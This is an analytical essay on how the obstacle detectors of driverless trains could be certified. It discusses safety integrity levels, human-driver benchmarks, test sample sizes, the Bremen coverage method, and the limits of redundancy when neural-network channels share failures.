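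A suburban train running around the clock on a line with people constantly near the rails might meet two obstacles a day, which gives an obstacle rate $\lambda$ of about 0.083 per hour. A regional train on a quiet branch might meet one in 10,000 hours.

Accident records suggest a value in between. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, studied 921 events in one European region between January 2022 and January 2024. The region has about 700 train trips a day, and the researchers assume 1.5 hours per trip, which gives roughly 800,000 train-hours, or one event per 870 hours. They estimate that drivers avoid about 12% of collisions, so a train would meet an obstacle about once in 770 hours. This rate is rough and probably too high for this purpose, because the records include wild animals and thrown stones.

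The table shows how many obstacles the detector may miss in each case.

| Highest hazard rate | 2 obstacles a day | 1 in 770 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ per hour (catastrophic) | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10^{-7}$ per hour (critical; upper limit of SIL 3) | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ per hour (upper limit of SIL 1) | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 10 |

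To meet the same $10^{-7}$ target, the detector on the suburban train has to be 830 times better than the one on the branch line. The formula also doesn't account for harmless misses, such as when a missed person steps off the track in time, and $p$ is an average over the mix of obstacles on the line. A detector with an excellent average could still miss nearly every fallen tree if trees are rare enough.

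### SIL 3, SIL 1 or 1%

The paper design for slow freight trains assumes SIL 3 and a hazard rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour, which matches the EU's target for critical accidents.

Experts in the ATO-RISK project assessed each function separately. They sorted possible accidents into severity classes, considered what else might prevent each one, and read a tolerable failure rate off a matrix in a German pre-standard, DIN VDE V 0831-103. They chose this partly qualitative method because Germany lacks the data for a fully numerical one. Thomas and Conrad report that the resulting levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

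The matrix is imprecise. The project compared its results with estimates of human error and with accident statistics, and required them to agree only to within a factor of 10. As a benchmark, it cites an older model of train collisions that was too pessimistic by a factor of 3.6. Each SIL also spans only a factor of 10, so a function could be assigned SIL 1 or SIL 2 just because the method is imprecise.

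safe.trAIn (2025) dropped the hourly rate. The project's slides give the aim as "overall as good as driver" and argue that because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, the right measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the miss probability. The target is 1%, drawn from ATO-RISK and further analysis.

How strict a 1% miss rate is depends on the line. On the branch line, it gives one miss per million hours, which is a tenth of the SIL 1 limit but ten times the SIL 3 limit. With one obstacle every 770 hours, it gives a miss every 77,000 hours, slightly outside SIL 1. The suburban train would miss an obstacle every 1,200 hours, or 50 days, which nobody would accept. So people who want SIL 3 and people who want 1% may partly be disagreeing about how often trains meet obstacles.

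A developer can test a per-obstacle target directly, without relying on a count of obstacles, which no railway keeps properly. However, the target doesn't account for how often a train meets obstacles. If an operator moves a train from the quiet branch to a line with one obstacle in 770 hours, its detector still meets the 1% target, but its hazard rate rises 13-fold. A never-updated model might serve on several lines over 35 years, so its approval would need to state the highest encounter rate it covers as well as the miss probability.

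The 1% is only a proposal, and in tests safe.trAIn's detector did not find obstacles well enough for its intended use. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig and Walter, 2025) reports this result. It is the final report from TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, the assessment company that derived the project's safety requirements.

There is no European figure for how reliable the detector must be. Europe's Rail, the EU's joint research programme with the industry, has analysed the software that drives the train. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) give that software credit for independent safeguards, such as the automatic train protection that prevents speeding, before they assign integrity levels. Even then, they could not confirm the designers' assumption that Basic Integrity was enough for the driving functions. They leave perception to a separate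 part of the programme. An applicant could claim similar credit for fences and level-crossing barriers when certifying a detector, but must not count them twice, since they already reduce $\lambda$.

### How good is a human driver?

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the driver can legally serve as the reference system. They work at DZSF, but their paper is not an official position. Under the regulation, a reference system must have an acceptable safety record, still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar conditions. Tagiew and Balaji point out that "similar" doesn't mean "identical", and that experts already regard a colour camera as similar to the human eye.

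LiDAR and radar aren't similar to an eye, so a detector that uses them can't rely only on the simple comparison with a human driver. The applicant must use another reference system or one of the other two routes to show at least equal safety. This is awkward because the extra sensors are meant to make the detector better than a driver at night.

Measuring a driver's reliability is harder than making the legal argument. Thomas and Conrad mention an assumed human error rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour, which they call simplistic. ATO-RISK gives figures of about that size, but per action rather than per hour. For an obstacle the driver can clearly recognise, one method gives an error probability of 0.1% and another gives 0.3 to 0.9%. The unit matters because one error in every 1,000 encounters on the branch line means $10^{-7}$ errors per hour, a ten-thousandth of the rate Thomas and Conrad mention.

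Both methods adapt general tables of human error to the railway, but they agree only when it is immediately clear whether an object is an obstacle. When it isn't, the second method, which takes more account of perception, gives error probabilities of up to 100%, and the two methods' estimates differ by as much as a factor of 100.

Lahneche and colleagues started from accidents instead. Railways record collisions but few of the occasions when a driver stopped in time, so nobody knows how many obstacles drivers met. The researchers therefore assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve. Under this assumption, every obstacle in those conditions leads to a recorded collision, so they could estimate how common obstacles are from the collision rate there.

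Trains in the region did 41.55% of their running by day on straight track, and the other 58.45% at night or in curves. Of the 611 accidents with usable locations, 33.72% happened in the good conditions and 66.28% in the poor ones. If obstacles are equally common in both, the share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is

$$1 - \frac{0.3372/0.4155}{0.6628/0.5845} \approx 0.28$$

with an interval from 16% to 40%. Since good visibility covers only 41.55% of running, drivers avoid about 12% of collisions overall.

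The study makes strong assumptions. It counts track as curved if the radius is below 10 km, which includes curves so gentle that on open ground a driver can often see well ahead. If drivers avoid 10% of collisions in the conditions where the study assumes they avoid none, the figure for good visibility rises from 28% to about 36%. Obstacles such as wild animals may also be more common at night, which would push the figure down. Four of the six authors work at Futurail, a company that develops driverless-train technology and would gain from a low benchmark. Even so, the finding is physically plausible, because a train at 130 km/h needs about 650 m to stop, and in the Japanese accident statistics that Tagiew and Balaji collect, drivers saw fallen trees at a median of 60 m and fallen rocks at 30 m.

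Using Danish safety reports for 2019, Rosić and colleagues find that over 93% of events with moving obstacles, such as people and road vehicles, were avoided collisions. Danish railways recorded more than 1,200 near misses that year. These include people who got out of the way themselves, perhaps because of the horn, while Lahneche and colleagues consider only obstacles for which the train had to stop, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Neither percentage is the probability that a driver fails to see something.

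Turning "as good as a driver" into a number depends on what counts as a failure. A driver who sees a car at 300 m, sounds the horn and brakes hard will still hit it. ATO-RISK would count that as a correct action, while Lahneche and colleagues count it as a failure. The same driver can therefore have an error probability below 1% and a collision-avoidance rate below 30%. The second figure does not mean that a detector may overlook 70% of obstacles. A detector that misses a third of obstacles and sees the rest at 700 m would avoid far more collisions than a driver by day on straight track, but it would run into the missed third at full speed without sounding the horn.

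The best controlled data on how drivers detect obstacles come from a DZSF project that put 43 qualified drivers in simulators and recorded 711 reactions. Cubes 90 or 180 cm wide appeared about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. Tagiew and Balaji published the reaction times and distances. They concede that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes the drivers missed altogether, which is needed to set a miss target. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear every few kilometres, whereas a driver on a real line may go months without meeting an obstacle.

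A German pre-standard, DIN SPEC 91516, is meant to turn human performance into requirements for AI in automated trains. In 2025, Tagiew and Balaji listed it as not yet published, and Thomas and Conrad described it as work in progress. Until there is an agreed measurement, an applicant who relies on the driver comparison has to convince the assessor that the benchmark is sound as well as the detector. A defensible comparison covers how often the detector sees each type of obstacle, at what distance, and in what conditions. By that standard, 1% is a reasonable proposal for plainly visible obstacles, but the evidence doesn't support it as an average over everything a train might hit.

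### Can the target change after approval?

The European railway has binding technical specifications for interoperability, and the Commission could one day add a detection target to them. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a learned safety component of a rail vehicle can count as high-risk, but most of the Act's provisions don't apply directly to products covered by the rail interoperability directive. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new railway rules, including these specifications. The requirements include data quality, record-keeping and accuracy, but they set no limit on how many obstacles a train may miss.

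The standard of "existing safety" also changes over time. Rosić and colleagues explain that the EU calculates its common safety targets from the safety levels railways achieved in earlier years. If driverless trains and better level crossings make the railway safer, an applicant in 2050 will have to match a higher level than one in 2030. Regulation 402/2013 applies to changes to the railway, so an unmodified train doesn't automatically face the newer benchmark. A model that is never updated could therefore remain lawful even when it no longer meets what the authority would require of a new one.

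The detector would still be supervised after approval. EPSF receives more than 20,000 reports of safety events a year from French operators, and both EPSF and the operators audit whether safety measures continue to work. These reports and audits would reveal a detector that met its target at approval and then caused too many collisions, but only after the collisions had happened.

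## Can testing show that a frozen detector is reliable enough?

Testing on a few hundred well-chosen obstacles is enough to support a miss probability of 1%, the target that safe.trAIn proposed. Supporting a hazard rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour takes about 30 million hours of faultless running, or tens of thousands of realistic obstacles on a line of average risk. These figures come from one short formula, and most of the difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

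### How many obstacles in a row

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then detects all of $n$ obstacles with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester picks the highest miss probability that is acceptable and makes the test long enough that a detector this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

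Engineers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a detector with miss probability $p$ or worse would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

For $p$ = 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299 obstacles without a miss. For $p$ = 0.01%, the tester needs 29,956. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the number of obstacles needed is close to $3/p$.

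The same reasoning applies to operating hours. A system with hazard rate $h$ runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure with probability $e^{-hT}$, so $T$ must be at least $3/h$. For $10^{-7}$ per hour that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one train running nonstop. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years. If the operator scraps the trains after 35 years, they will have run only 17.5 million hours, too few to show that the model met the target even if it was never updated and never failed dangerously.

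One miss makes the test much longer. The tester now needs the probability of *at most one* miss to be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No miss | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss probability below 1% | 299 obstacles | 473 | 628 |
| Miss probability below 0.01% | about 30,000 obstacles | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| Hazard rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million | 63 million |

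The tester has to fix the rule for passing before the test starts. A tester who planned 299 obstacles and saw one miss can claim only that the miss probability is below about 1.6%. Adding another 174 obstacles and using the second column would give a bad detector two ways to pass, and one with a true miss probability of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Detectors that meet the limit can also fail these tests. A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of detecting 299 in a row. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector needs a miss probability of about 0.035%.

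### Retraining resets the count

After a miss, the developer will want to add the missed obstacle to the training data and retrain the detector. Retraining changes the weights, and the earlier successes were achieved with the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that repairing an ordinary program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this fault could make the program. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This applies even more to a neural network, because retraining can change every weight, while a programmer may change only three lines of code.

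Repeated attempts also weaken the test. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a true miss probability of 1%, and tests each on 299 fresh obstacles. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer reuses the same 299 obstacles each time, a pass is even weaker evidence, because each new model has in effect been fitted to the test.

A developer could try to use the steady fall in misses as evidence by applying a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the failures found so far. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. The common faults show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

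Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated the record of a test program to an aviation-style target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. The extrapolation predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

### What counts as one obstacle

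At ten images a second, 299 images make up 30 seconds of video. A train at 130 km/h covers about 1,080 m in that time, so all 299 could show the same fallen tree. If the network recognises the tree in one image, it will probably recognise it in the next, because the view has barely changed, so the tester would learn about only one encounter.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If a test has $k$ obstacles with $m$ images of each, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results for the same obstacle agree, the images are worth

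$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 30 obstacles with 100 images each. If the network always gets either all or none of an obstacle's images right, $\rho$ is 1 and the 3,000 images are worth 30. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth 59. Thirty encounters without a miss support only the claim that the miss probability is below 9.5%, even though a developer could truthfully report 3,000 correct images out of 3,000.

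Test results on different obstacles can also be dependent. Tagiew and colleagues staged their images with amateur actors at a rail test centre in Görlitz. Scenes with the same actors, on the same track, in the same weeks share many of the factors that might make a network succeed or fail.

The formula also assumes that the test obstacles are a random sample of those the train will meet. Consider a detector that misses 0.1% of people and vehicles but 20% of fallen trees. If one test obstacle in 100 is a fallen tree, the average miss probability is 0.3%, and the detector has a 41% chance of passing the 299-obstacle test. On a wooded line where one obstacle in five is a fallen tree, it would miss about 4% of obstacles. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The same problem arises when the environment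 changes after a frozen model has been tested.

UL 4600 suggests counting a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face under it. Under this rule, testers also have to examine the correct answers, using a tool that shows which pixels influenced each one.

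### Why hours are hopeless and obstacles may not be

Butler and Finelli's main result is about life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system under real conditions and wait for failures. For their aviation target, the expected wait for a first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They call failure rates below $10^{-7}$ per hour "ultrareliable", so the SIL 3 limit for trains is at the edge of the range where they consider testing infeasible.

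Butler and Finelli also examine systems that receive inputs rarely. An obstacle detector resembles these more than an autopilot because, although it analyses images all day, it can miss an obstacle only when there is one. They calculate the test time for their aviation target, assuming that each test input takes a tenth of a second. Testing takes 1.1 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second in service, but 16 days if it receives one a month. The accident records that Lahneche and colleagues studied suggest one obstacle every 770 hours, or about one a month.

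A developer can skip the empty track and test only encounters with obstacles. If a train meets one obstacle every 770 hours, a hazard rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour allows one miss in about 13,000 obstacles, and a test needs some 39,000 obstacles without a miss to show this. On a quiet branch line with one obstacle every 10,000 hours, 3,000 are enough, while a suburban line with two a day needs 2.5 million.

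The 16-day estimate is far too optimistic, a problem Butler and Finelli acknowledge for accelerated tests in general. Checking whether each answer was right often takes longer than running the system, and producing a realistic obstacle takes longer still. If each staged approach with a real train took half an hour, 39,000 approaches would take more than two years of testing around the clock. Staged obstacles are also not a random sample of real ones.

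According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for safety validation at SIL 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Can prior evidence shorten the test?

The formula assumes no prior knowledge of the detector, but assessors usually know how the developer works and how similar products performed. A Bayesian calculation lets them use this knowledge.

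Suppose an assessor believes before the test that the detector misses either 0.1% or 1% of obstacles. If the assessor gives the 0.1% rate a 90% chance, 83 obstacles without a miss bring the chance of the 1% rate below 5%. That is far fewer than the 299 needed to show, without a prior, that the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the assessor starts at 50:50, the test needs 326. The number needed depends heavily on the prior belief, and the test cannot show whether that belief was justified.

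Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of such arguments, because nobody can be certain that a claim about reliability is true. They look for a cautious way to use it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles. The most cautious reading of the remaining 1% doubt is that the detector misses everything. The chance that it misses the next obstacle is then at most

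$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 1.1\%$$

Nearly all of this comes from the doubt. Making the expert's claim ten times stronger, at the same confidence, would barely lower the result.

With conventional software, an assessor can base a prior belief on traceable requirements, code reviews and test coverage. A neural network lacks these, but its developer can offer results from simulated images or the record of an earlier release trained on similar data. Such records favour models that are released regularly, because the assessor can base some confidence in each release on the one before it. A never-updated model has no earlier release, although its developer could run a prototype for years before freezing the final version.

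### The Bremen method, step by step

Gleirscher and colleagues proposed a test that takes account of what happens inside the network, and Peleska and colleagues revised it later the same year. The researchers object to simple sampling because the obstacles a person considers different may not be the ones the network processes differently. For example, a person would count a birch and a spruce as different trees, but the network may handle them the same way and handle a spruce in front of snow quite differently.

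The first version has four steps.

1. Divide the images that the network calls "obstacle" into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a path of gradual changes leads from one to the other and the network answers "obstacle" all the way along it. If every path crosses a region where the network answers "no obstacle", the images belong to different classes.
2. Draw random images from a large database of obstacles until every class has at least one. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem: how many packets must a child buy to get every card in a series?
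3. Repeat such runs many times. This gives an estimate of each class's share of the images, and of how many draws are almost always enough to cover all of them.
4. Assume that the tests have overlooked a kind of obstacle which the network misses, and that it turns up with probability $p_u$. Work out how many draws would almost certainly have included it, and make that many. If it doesn't appear, conclude that it doesn't exist or is rarer than $p_u$.

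If many images fit no class, the developer has to retrain the network, find the new classes and start the runs again.

For classes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_\ell$, the expected number of draws to cover them all is

$$E = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

If a network has three classes that correspond to people (70% of obstacles), vehicles (25%) and trees (5%), the formula gives an average of 20.7 draws to cover all three. Almost all the waiting is for a tree. Being 95% sure of covering all three classes takes 59 draws, because the chance of drawing no tree in 59 draws is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%.

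Suppose a fourth kind of obstacle, say cable drums, makes up 1% of the total and the network always misses it. The other shares shrink slightly, and the expected number of draws rises to 103. To be 95% sure of drawing at least one cable drum, the tester needs 299 draws.

This is the same number of independent images as at the start of the section, because ruling out an overlooked class whose probability is $p_u$ is the same problem as ruling out a miss probability of $p_u$.

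Peleska and colleagues' larger example supports this. It uses invented figures, with ten types of obstacle and at most two present at once. Each of the 55 combinations has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, making 330 classes of error. Drawing every class at least once takes 52,617 draws on average. They use five batches of 90,000 images, 450,000 in all, and conclude that any overlooked class has a probability of at most $10^{-5}$. The plain zero-failure formula gives the same limit for 450,000 images at 99% confidence, without dividing errors into classes.

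They don't promise to reduce the number of images needed. They calculate that simple sampling would need 367,702 images, far more than 299, because they want to measure a miss probability of around 4% to within a tenth of a percentage point at 99.9% confidence. They can accept a 4% miss probability for one network because their design combines several channels.

The classes offer a kind of coverage that ordinary code coverage cannot provide for a network. If a test set missed some region of the network's behaviour, the tester could see the gap and fill it. That would be useful evidence in a safety case if the classes have the meaning the method requires.

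It is doubtful that testing can show that a frozen detector misses obstacles rarely enough. When the network overlooks a tree, its output is the same as for an empty track. Peleska and colleagues tell the two cases apart by the label a person gave the image, so a class of misses is counted only after someone has drawn and labelled a picture of such an obstacle. The network's structure does not reveal that it would miss an obstacle absent from those pictures, such as a cable drum.

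Weijing Shi and others proposed another way to reduce the number of samples. The tester starts with a looser definition of failure, so that failures are common, and then tightens it in stages. If 1% of images fail under the loose definition and 1% of those also fail under the real one, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, and the tester can estimate each 1% with a modest sample. But the second stage needs many images that nearly fail, and these would have to come from a simulator because a railway cannot generate enough of them. Peleska and colleagues reject the approach mainly because it ignores the network's internal structure.

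### Handwritten digits and a missing database

Peleska and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They treated 0, 1 and 2 as obstacles and 3 to 9 as a clear track. Their software blends one image linearly into another and checks whether the network's answer stays the same throughout. It sorted the 60,000 training images into five classes, apart from a handful of errors.

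The network missed 6 "obstacles" among the training images and 52 among the 10,000 test images. The paper reports these as 0.1% and 0.52% of all images, though the first figure should be 0.01%. But only images that show an obstacle can produce a miss. There were 18,623 of these in the training set and about 3,100 in the test set, so the miss probability was about 0.03% in training and 1.7% in testing, some 50 times higher. Classes and probabilities estimated from training images can therefore be a very poor guide to how often the network will miss obstacles in new images.

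They conclude that the network is suitable for the obstacle detection system of a driverless freight train, but the trial can't support that. The network had roughly 26,000 weights and its images had 784 pixels, whereas a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million values. Sorting the largest group of digits, about 41,000 images, took 3.4 hours on one processor core. More processors would shorten this, and the authors expect the method to cope with colour images. But nobody knows how many classes a real detector has. If it had hundreds of thousands, covering them all would take millions of images.

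They planned to continue with OSDaR23, the railway dataset, and no published application to real track images seems to have followed.

Gleirscher and colleagues also assume that a tester can draw independent random samples from a large collection of obstacle images. Six months later, Peleska and colleagues stated that no public dataset of real railway obstacles existed. They expect that even after real data become available, developers will rely heavily on augmentation, which makes new images by altering existing ones. Augmentation helps with training, but testing a detector on a hundred versions of one picture of a tree, with different light and added rain, mostly shows how well it detects that tree.

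Real encounters with obstacles accumulate slowly. In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, the railway recorded about 460 events a year. Half the images in the 450,000-image example show an obstacle, so at one image per event, the region would need almost 500 years to supply those 225,000 images.

At the same rate, the region would record 299 events in about eight months. A developer could mount a frozen model on trains that still have drivers, run it without access to the brakes, and compare its detections with the obstacles the trains met. This would be a fair test of the 1% target as an average, provided somebody also found the unreported near misses. It would not show that the detector finds 99% of each kind of obstacle. If fallen trees were one event in 100, the region would need 65 years to record 299 of them.

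## Can several imperfect detectors be combined into one that is good enough?

When engineers can't make one part reliable enough, they often install several, so that all of them have to fail before anyone is in danger. Two detection channels that each miss one obstacle in 25 would both miss the same obstacle one time in 625, if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Six such channels would all miss the same obstacle about once in 244 million encounters. Testers could then check each channel with a modest number of obstacles, instead of the 2.5 million that a direct test needs for a busy suburban line.

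### Six channels and two votes

Gleirscher and colleagues did this calculation for their paper design of a driverless freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h. Each detection module has two channels, a neural network and conventional image processing, and its voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring.

The train carries three modules, which must also differ from one another, so the developer needs three differently trained networks and three different conventional programs. A second voter compares the modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree, so the train hits a fallen tree at full speed only if all six channels miss it.

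The researchers assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a figure that testers would have to establish for each channel separately. They consider 2% the best that published results support for either technology. If the two channels miss obstacles independently, a module misses $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ of them. The researchers also assume that twice a day the train meets either an obstacle or conditions that blind its cameras, such as dense fog. The hazard rate for the whole system is then

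$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is almost 300 times better than their target of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

The paper wrongly gives the hazard rate of a single module as about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. Its own inputs give $2/24 \times 0.0016$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$. The published figure would fit roughly one obstacle a day instead of two. The error doesn't affect the final result, and a single module is far too unreliable at either rate.

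### What if all six miss the same tree?

Each multiplication in the calculation assumes that the channels' misses are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of each channel's misses are obstacles that all six channels miss, such as dark trunks on dark ballast. The system then misses $0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004$ of all obstacles, and the hazard rate is $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, over 300 times the target. To meet the target, no more than about 0.003% of each channel's misses can be shared by all six.

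This can happen even if the channels share no defect, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose that each channel misses 1% of the easy obstacles and 31% of the hard ones, and that one obstacle in ten is hard. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the channels are completely independent within each group, all six miss a hard obstacle with probability $0.31^6$, or about 0.09%.

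| Six channels, each missing 4% of obstacles | Share that all six miss | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 290 times better |
| One obstacle in ten is hard | $8.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 74 times worse |
| 1% of misses shared by all | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 330 times worse |
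| All misses shared | 0.04 | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 33,000 times worse |

A looser target allows the channels to share more of their misses. On a line where the train meets one obstacle every 770 hours, the shared part can be as high as 0.19%. If the target is safe.trAIn's miss probability of 1%, all six channels could share a quarter of their misses. A tester could also check that target directly by testing the combined detector on 299 obstacles, without any argument about independence.

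Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, accepts this kind of redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. That covers a broken camera but not a network's failure to recognise a tree. They therefore want to certify the detector under UL 4600, which lets the developer count failures caused by imperfect training in the calculation.

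### A test of independence that looks at pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to show that the channels are independent. For each test image, the tester uses an existing method to map the pixels that were essential to the network's answer and those that were essential to the conventional program's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two series of maps vary together more than chance would explain. If the maps are dependent, the developer retrains the network on other data or changes its structure. If they aren't, the researchers conclude that the two channels also miss obstacles independently.

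That conclusion doesn't follow. Two channels that both recognise a fallen tree will both rely on the pixels that show the tree, so a pair of good channels ought to fail the test. Two channels can also rely on different pixels and still miss the same tree. The network might respond to the texture of bark and the conventional program to a long straight edge, and a layer of snow would hide both. Finally, a chi-squared test can miss dependence that is too weak for the sample to reveal, and here even three shared misses in 100,000 would matter.

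The researchers do address one shared cause, bad weather. They expect a camera in thick fog to detect that its images are identical and contain no shapes, and a camera in a snowstorm to detect that its images are noise. At least one channel should then report a fault and stop the train. This is plausible for fog that hides everything. But all six channels depend on cameras, and in thin fog or at dusk the cameras still produce normal-looking images in which a trunk is hard to see.

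A more direct test would count the obstacles that both channels miss. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much data this would take for two channels. Even if the errors are uncorrelated, showing that precisely enough takes about as many samples as testing the combined system. On the suburban line, their formula gives at least 2.3 million obstacles, compared with 2.5 million for testing the combined system, so the tester would save almost nothing. Butler and Finelli had earlier reached the same view of ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

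### Separate teams make the same mistakes

The best-known experiment on independence concerns ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

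Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently. On two occasions, eight programs failed together. The common faults occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers had assumed, for example, that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited numerical precision.

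Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Their result comes from one small application, and they conclude only that using several versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of multi-version programming still attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did.

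In its guidance on diverse programming, CENELEC's railway standard *EN 50716* (2023) similarly warns that diverse versions "too often fail on the same inputs", even if they use different algorithms. It adds that no effective method exists for assessing how diverse two versions are. An assessor who reads this will want strong evidence that a conventional program and a neural network fail independently.

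Neural networks may be worse in this respect, because developers often train them on similar pictures. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of two image classifiers, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the networks always fail together. On handwritten letters and small photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the network's structure or its starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data helped most, but only lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. Chi-squared tests on the errors rejected independence every time.

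If each channel has miss probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, both channels miss an obstacle with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If each channel misses 4% of obstacles ($p$ = 4%) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. This rises to 1.1% with a correlation of $\rho$ = 0.25 and to 2.5% with $\rho$ = 0.6, at which point the second channel removes less than half of the first channel's misses. Even with a correlation of 0.01, a second channel can reduce the miss rate by at most a factor of 100, however good the channels are. Two 4% channels can meet the 1% target if the correlation is below about 0.22.

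Adding more networks didn't solve the problem. Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks that each classified about 91% of the letters correctly. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4%. The researchers also rewarded two networks during training for making different errors. This pushed the correlation between their errors below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

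More recent measurements on object detectors gave a similar result. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on scenes from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector got 80.6% of the objects right. With five different detectors, at least one was right on 95.6%, and all five got the other 4.4% wrong. If the other four had been as accurate as the first, and all five had made independent errors, they would all have been wrong on only about 0.03%. Adding a second detector helped least when it came from the same family, raising the share that at least one got right to only about 85%, while the best pair of different designs reached 93%. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) found a similar set of cases that most models got wrong in a quite different task, classifying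 the pixels of images with many colour bands. Seven or more of the ten models were wrong on 30% of the pixels that at least one got wrong.

None of these experiments used railway images or paired a network with a conventional program, and their error rates are mostly far above 4%, so the correlation between Gleirscher and colleagues' two channels could be much lower than in these experiments. But they would need it to be several orders of magnitude lower, and neither the network experiments nor Knight and Leveson's 27 conventional programs give any reason to expect that.

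### Lidar, radar, maps and checkers

Detectors might fail together less often if their sensors worked on different physical principles. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. When they gave each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a crude imitation of different sensors, the correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the hazard rate to fall further if the train they studied carries radar and lidar.

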